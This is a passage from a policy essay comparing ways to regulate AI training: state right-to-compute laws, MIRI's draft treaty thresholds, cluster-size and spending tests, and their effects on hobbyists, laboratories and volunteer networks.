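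Neither text protects only individuals. Both define computational resources as any tools or infrastructure that help with computation, including analogue ones, which covers everything from an abacus to a data centre. Both mention "citizens'" rights, which might help a city argue that companies are not covered. But the exception for nuisances from data centres would be unnecessary if the law did not protect data centre owners. The definition of a restriction also covers limits on an owner's "invitees", which might include a cloud company's customers.

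The phrase "lawful purposes" is another weak point. If Montana banned training above a certain size, its lawyers could argue that such training was no longer lawful and therefore no longer protected. A court might reject this reading because it would leave the Act with almost no effect, but the text does not rule it out.

Montana's Act is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or pass an AI training law that overrides it. The Act cites the state constitution, but that does not prevent this, because the courts decide what the constitution protects. For now, the Act mainly restrains cities, counties and state agencies.

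No other state appears to have enacted a right-to-compute law. New Hampshire came close, but its bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. Legislators have also introduced bills in South Carolina and Virginia, and one in Idaho failed in committee. New Hampshire's House had earlier rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject. Later legislators would have found an amendment much harder to undo than a statute.

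### Freedom for home users or for data centres?

Supporters of a right to compute see computers as the modern equivalent of the printing press. Barkley and Chinault argue in *Right to Compute Explained* that people should be free to own tools and experiment with them, and that the government should punish fraud or sabotage instead of restricting the machines. One of their examples is a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. The argument that computing is protected speech has some support in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, although those cases concerned publishing code, not running it.

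Barkley and Chinault also object to thresholds that apply only to large developers. They accept that California's vetoed SB 1047 was aimed at the largest companies, but think it would have made lower thresholds easier to pass later. They call the bill a "permission slip", which is too strong because it would have required safety plans, not licences. Their worry about later changes is more reasonable, since cheaper training will pressure lawmakers to lower thresholds.

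Critics think right-to-compute bills mainly benefit large companies. The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) warns that most of the bills would hold almost any local government restriction on AI to a very high legal standard. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* points out that the bills appeared just as technology companies were looking for places to build data centres, some of which had met local opposition over environmental harm, strain on the grid and higher electricity costs.

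The critics are right about the likely near-term effects. No state now stops people from using ordinary computers at home, while many towns are arguing about data centres. Montana's nuisance exception would let a town act against persistent noise, but probably not against higher electricity bills, which are not usually a legal nuisance. However, the same text could help home users later if a city or state agency tried to restrict them. A legislature that wanted to help only those users could limit the right to individuals, as the Alaskan court did, and leave data centres to ordinary regulation.

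### Would a rule on frontier training pass?

If a Montana agency tried to regulate the training of the most powerful models, preventing an AI-assisted biological attack would surely count as a compelling interest, and the Act's four examples are not a complete list. The agency would have more trouble proving that its rule was "demonstrably necessary", since the worst harms have not happened.

American courts have varied in how much evidence of future harm they require. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, because the state could not show that the games caused children to act aggressively. A year earlier the Court had upheld a federal ban on training and advising foreign terrorist groups, largely because it deferred to the government's judgement about national security. A state agency regulating AI might receive less deference than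 the federal government did in the terrorism case.

The agency would also have to explain why it chose its threshold, since compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. It could argue that it has few other measures before training begins. The strength of that argument depends on what the rule requires and whom it covers.

| State rule | Does it restrict ownership or use? | Hardest part to justify |
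|---|---|---|
| Report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Perhaps not, since the developer can still train | Little, if the report is short |
| Licence for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Why reports and outside testing are not enough |
| Licence for runs above 10²² FLOP | Yes | Why hobbyists and universities need licences |
| Ban on all training at home | Yes | Why the ban includes harmless training |

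A reporting duty like the one in California's SB 53 would probably survive Montana's test. A licence for the largest runs could survive if the agency had good evidence that lighter measures had failed. The last two rules would be much harder to defend. The test would therefore give home users real protection against state agencies, even though it also covers everyone else.

### When Congress acts

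Montana's Act cannot protect anyone from a federal training law. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, and the Montana Legislature included a section confirming that the Act does not pre-empt federal laws. A state constitutional amendment would have the same limit. Federal agents destroyed Monson's cannabis plants even though they were legal in California.

A state can still refuse to help enforce a federal law. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local police to run background checks on gun buyers. Montana could therefore make federal agencies rely on their own staff to enforce a law on AI training, which would be practical for a few data centres but not for thousands of homes.

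## Which line would work best?

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI training without restricting personal computing can draw the line in five main ways: by the total compute used to train a model, the size of the cluster, the type of chip, the developer's size or spending, or the purpose of the training. California's SB 53 combines compute with revenue. A draft treaty, the strictest detailed proposal that explicitly exempts personal computing, combines compute with cluster size.

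### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the treaty they think this would require. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. Scher and colleagues call the treaty's numbers best guesses and accept that governments don't yet want such a treaty.

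| Compute in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, when modifying an existing model | Banned |

In the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors the code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. The accompanying notes contradict the treaty text by describing this band as requiring a report but no approval. A small laboratory could write a report in a day but might wait months for two governments to send inspectors. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a run go ahead if the treaty agency did not reply within 30 days.

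The limits apply to each run, so a hobbyist with four RTX 5090s would have to train a single model for about 11 months to reach the first limit.

Large data centres could keep running existing models, but inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and controls on the chips to check that nobody was training a forbidden one. If the inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first and could, as a last resort, face military strikes on the facilities.

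### What counts as one cluster

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to the treaty's technical body. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Chips count as one cluster if they meet any of these conditions:

- they are in the same place
- the connections between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total
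- someone has networked them to work together

The first condition covers an owner who leaves a room full of machines unconnected. The second sets a minimum speed far above that of a home internet connection, but the third has no minimum speed, so it covers a volunteer network.

By the 16-bit speeds used for training, 16 H100s equal about 76 RTX 5090s. But the treaty adds up total processing performance (TPP), the score in US export controls, and the gaming card does better on that measure:

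16 × 15,840 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 37.8

A set of 38 cards would therefore be over the limit. It would cost about $190,000 at September 2026 prices and draw about 22 kilowatts, so hardly anyone has one at home. But 38 gamers could bring that many cards to a weekend tournament, and the definition has no exception for chips that are together only temporarily. If volunteers used 38 gaming cards to simulate proteins, those cards would also count as a cluster, even though they were not training AI.

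These examples assume that gaming cards are "AI chips". The draft's definition includes graphics processors designed mainly for AI, and may include other hardware that people can repurpose for AI. The draft leaves the details to an annex, which could exclude tournaments and protein simulations.

People could keep smaller sets of chips at home as long as they did not combine them into a set above the limit, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments would also have to stop owners from breaking up a large cluster to escape the rules. As with the ban on combining exempt radioactive samples, officials enforcing the ban on combining chips would need to prove only what someone had built, while the ban on moving chips would require proof of motive.

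Governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone was buying enough chips to build a cluster. The paper suggests monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 5090s exceed that threshold in TPP, so a hobbyist who bought four at once might appear in a government record. The paper rejects registering every such chip, on the grounds that few are likely to remain outside the declared clusters.

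Other parts of the draft have no exemption for small owners. A government would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within the country, and wait for approval. Read literally, this could apply to someone selling a used graphics card to a neighbour. That is probably unintended, since under the draft, inspectors would recognise AI chips by features such as their large, fast memory. The annex should still exclude gaming cards explicitly.

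### Why 16 chips?

The cluster limit is meant to make the ban on large training runs enforceable. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would perform

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

in a year. They would pass the 10²² limit in less than three weeks but take five years to reach 10²⁴. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* makes the more cautious assumption of faster training, and puts the second figure at 730 days. On either estimate, someone with an unregistered cluster could easily train in the middle band without telling anyone, so the approval rule would depend partly on honesty.

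Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. It therefore set the ban slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek v3, at a level that costs about a million dollars to reach. The margin also allows for training methods that need less compute and might appear before the treaty took effect.

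The lower limits are meant to keep ordinary people from breaking the rules by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. MIRI also considered how easily officials could find clusters. It thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. It concedes that officials probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16.

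One objection is that a limit of 16 H100s is too low. Sixteen H100s would take about 2,500 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, which has not caused a catastrophe, so a limit of 64 might seem safe. But 64 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the treaty's ban on training, in about 15 months. The objection is therefore to the ban itself, and someone who thinks models like Grok 4 are safe would want to raise both limits.

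The opposite objection came from within MIRI. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that the draft prohibited training across many small sites but did not make it hard enough to hide. It proposes that a set of chips should also count as a cluster if it has more memory than 16 H100s:

16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

Each hidden site could then hold fewer chips, so an evader would need more sites. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run. The change would not affect someone with RTX 5090s, because the TPP limit already allows only 37 of them and it takes 40 to reach 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

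Barnett suggests that if a memory limit were not enough, governments could lower the cluster limit or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. A lower cluster limit would require more intrusive tracking. Looking for suspicious transfers could involve monitoring ordinary customers' connections, and Barnett acknowledges that skilled evaders might still avoid detection.

### Restrictions on research

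The draft treaty's research rules would apply even to people who own no computer. They would restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict research on alternatives to machine learning and on decentralised methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

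The treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to ban. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research, and punish those who did. Interviews and tracking could extend to researchers in neighbouring fields. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do restricted work.

The earlier version also restricted training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware", which could have covered much of what hobbyists do. The later text drops those words, but its notes still suggest that governments might one day restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

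Scher and colleagues want to restrict research so that training doesn't become cheap enough for people to build dangerous AI on home computers. Restricting the research of a few thousand people is a smaller total burden than restricting what millions can own, but it limits speech and inquiry, which American courts protect more strongly than the right to own a computer.

The precedents cited for such rules do not settle whether the rules would be constitutional. One is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy is constitutional. Export control of encryption is a discouraging precedent because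 the United States abandoned most of it.

The treaty's personal exemption would also be easy to change. The head of the technical body could lower the compute or cluster limit immediately for security reasons, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. Home users would have no vote and no right to an exemption.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of large models. It argues that training compute has become a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A compute rule also has to specify what to count, for example when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or when a model keeps learning after its release.

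Their sample law would cover any person or company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They compare this to the regulation of banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky because of how the banks are run. Regulators usually approve medicines one by one, but a medicine changes little after it leaves the factory. Regulating the company also covers dangers that do not come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages security systems or a spy who steals a training method.

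Of the five designs, this one restricts home users the least. Its spending limit is about a thousand times the cost of the training run that MIRI would ban. It should also need revision less often than a compute limit, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Unlike the revenue test in SB 53, it would cover a new laboratory with billions in investment and no sales.

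A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in several areas of law, including banking and labour. So few companies work at the frontier that a bad-faith attempt to do this would probably be obvious.

The harder problem is a dangerous model that costs far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They write that strict rules on using or possessing powerful models might become necessary, but would pose "serious risks to personal liberty" and might not work without international cooperation. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A spending test could also miss a large project that runs on donated computing, unless the law counted the donation's value.

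The US government is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, so the definition of a frontier developer would decide whether small groups had to join. Developers may not currently know where the line is. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

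### Four cases

The table applies all five designs to four cases. The volunteer network resembles Covenant-72B, which took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The company trains one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half in each of two subsidiaries. "Covered" means that the developer or owner has some legal duty.

| Design | Hobbyist, four RTX 5090s | University laboratory, 64 H100s | Volunteers, 72-billion-parameter model | Company with two subsidiaries |
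|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (MIRI's limits) | Free for runs under 11 months | Approval for runs over five days | Approval | Banned |
| Cluster size (16 H100-equivalents) | Free | Covered | Covered, and could not run in homes | Covered |
| Chip type (data-centre chips) | Free | Covered | Covered with B200s, free with gaming cards | Covered |
| Developer's spending ($1 billion a year) | Free | Free | Free | Covered if the law adds up subsidiaries |
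| Purpose (personal use exempt) | Free, but perhaps not after publishing | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |

All five designs leave the hobbyist mostly alone, so they differ mainly in the middle columns. California's limit of 10²⁶ operations would also exempt the laboratory and the volunteers, and it would cover the company if the law added its subsidiaries' compute together.

Purpose is the weakest test. It would cover a student's smallest experiment at a university but exempt a billionaire who trained a huge model out of curiosity. Chip type is easy to check, but it would treat two volunteer networks differently if they trained identical models on different types of chips. Cluster size works well for a company, because even half of its training needs far more than 16 chips.

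Cluster size would also have worked for the real Covenant-72B. Each site needed at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so each would have had to register separately. A network of gaming computers would be harder to fit into the treaty. It would count as one cluster once it passed the limit, and clusters must be in declared facilities, so the volunteers could not legally take part from home.

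### Who trained the volunteers' model?

Lidin and colleagues let contributors join and leave Covenant-72B during its training run. That makes it hard to say who owned the computers at any moment, but a law could still identify the developer by who chose the model's design and data, who set the rules for accepting contributions, and who released the result. For Covenant, those were the people who organised the project and published it under their names.

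The organisers should therefore have the duties of a developer. They can test the model before they release it, which someone who lends a graphics card cannot do. Treating every contributor as a developer would also discourage harmless projects, since few people would join if they might be held responsible for a model they did not design.

Someone who contributes a hundred data-centre chips, however, could reasonably have to register them, just as they would if they used the chips alone. Registering the hardware would not make its owner responsible for the finished model.

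A network with no organiser would create what *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the "no off-switch problem". The law could hold whoever published the software responsible, but that would punish people for sharing code and raise the objections that Bernstein and Junger made. Under a milder approach, based on radio law, contributors would have no duty until a regulator publicly ordered the run to stop. They would then have to disconnect, just as the owner of an interfering router must switch it off. Some people would ignore the order, but those who joined in good faith would know what the law required.

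### Sellers, cloud companies and homes

Officials can learn about large amounts of computing from a few businesses. Scher and colleagues point out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory. Tracking chips from the factory to a data centre would involve few people, but tracking them to every home would create a register of private property, even if no inspector visited.

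Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent through the cloud. Keeping the chips out of homes would reduce the need for home inspections. Small buyers would lose some independence, however, since a laboratory that rents its computing depends on a company that can raise prices, close an account or hand over records. The policy would be easier to defend for data-centre chips than for gaming cards, which people buy for other reasons.

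Cloud companies could report their largest customers without looking at what those customers compute. The reporting threshold should be well below the one at which a developer's main duties begin. If those duties began at 10²⁶ FLOP and reporting at 10²⁴, a developer would have to split its computing among more than a hundred cloud companies to reach 10²⁶ without being reported. Someone would need to combine the companies' reports to find each customer's total. A laboratory that rented 64 H100s for a year would remain below 10²⁴.

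Inspecting homes would achieve much less. American officials would normally need a warrant for each house, and nearly all the powerful computers they found would be running games or harmless experiments. Even a home cluster just below the treaty limit would need five years to reach the banned level of training. Routine inspections would therefore intrude on many people for little benefit, though a warrant makes sense when sales records or a witness point to a particular house.

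### A combination of limits

A law could cover most cases with little intrusion by basing the main duties on a developer's spending. These duties would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year, counting their subsidiaries' spending and the value of any donated computing. A second limit, on the total compute used to train one model, would cover large projects that spend less. If that limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, a project like Covenant-72B would be exempt until it used about twenty times as much compute. For a shared training run, the organisers would have the duties.

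Owners would also have to register large clusters, but the limit could be much higher than 16 chips. A limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents would exempt every home and the laboratory with 64 H100s. A company that wanted to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would need about 32,000 H100s, so it would have to split them among more than 30 sites to avoid registering. Cloud reports and chip sales records would help officials detect such a split.

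Below these limits, people could train whatever they liked on their own machines without proving that their purpose was personal. The law should state this exemption in numbers and let only the legislature reduce it, so that officials could not by themselves extend the rules to homes.

This combination would not satisfy MIRI, because it would let anyone train models that the treaty bans. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could cause a catastrophe, governments would need limits closer to the treaty's and have to accept more intrusion. They could also set a lower limit only for the most worrying kinds of model, as the revoked federal order did for models trained on biological data. Even under that order's limit of 10²³ operations, the hobbyist with four gaming cards could train one biological model for more than nine years before having to report it.
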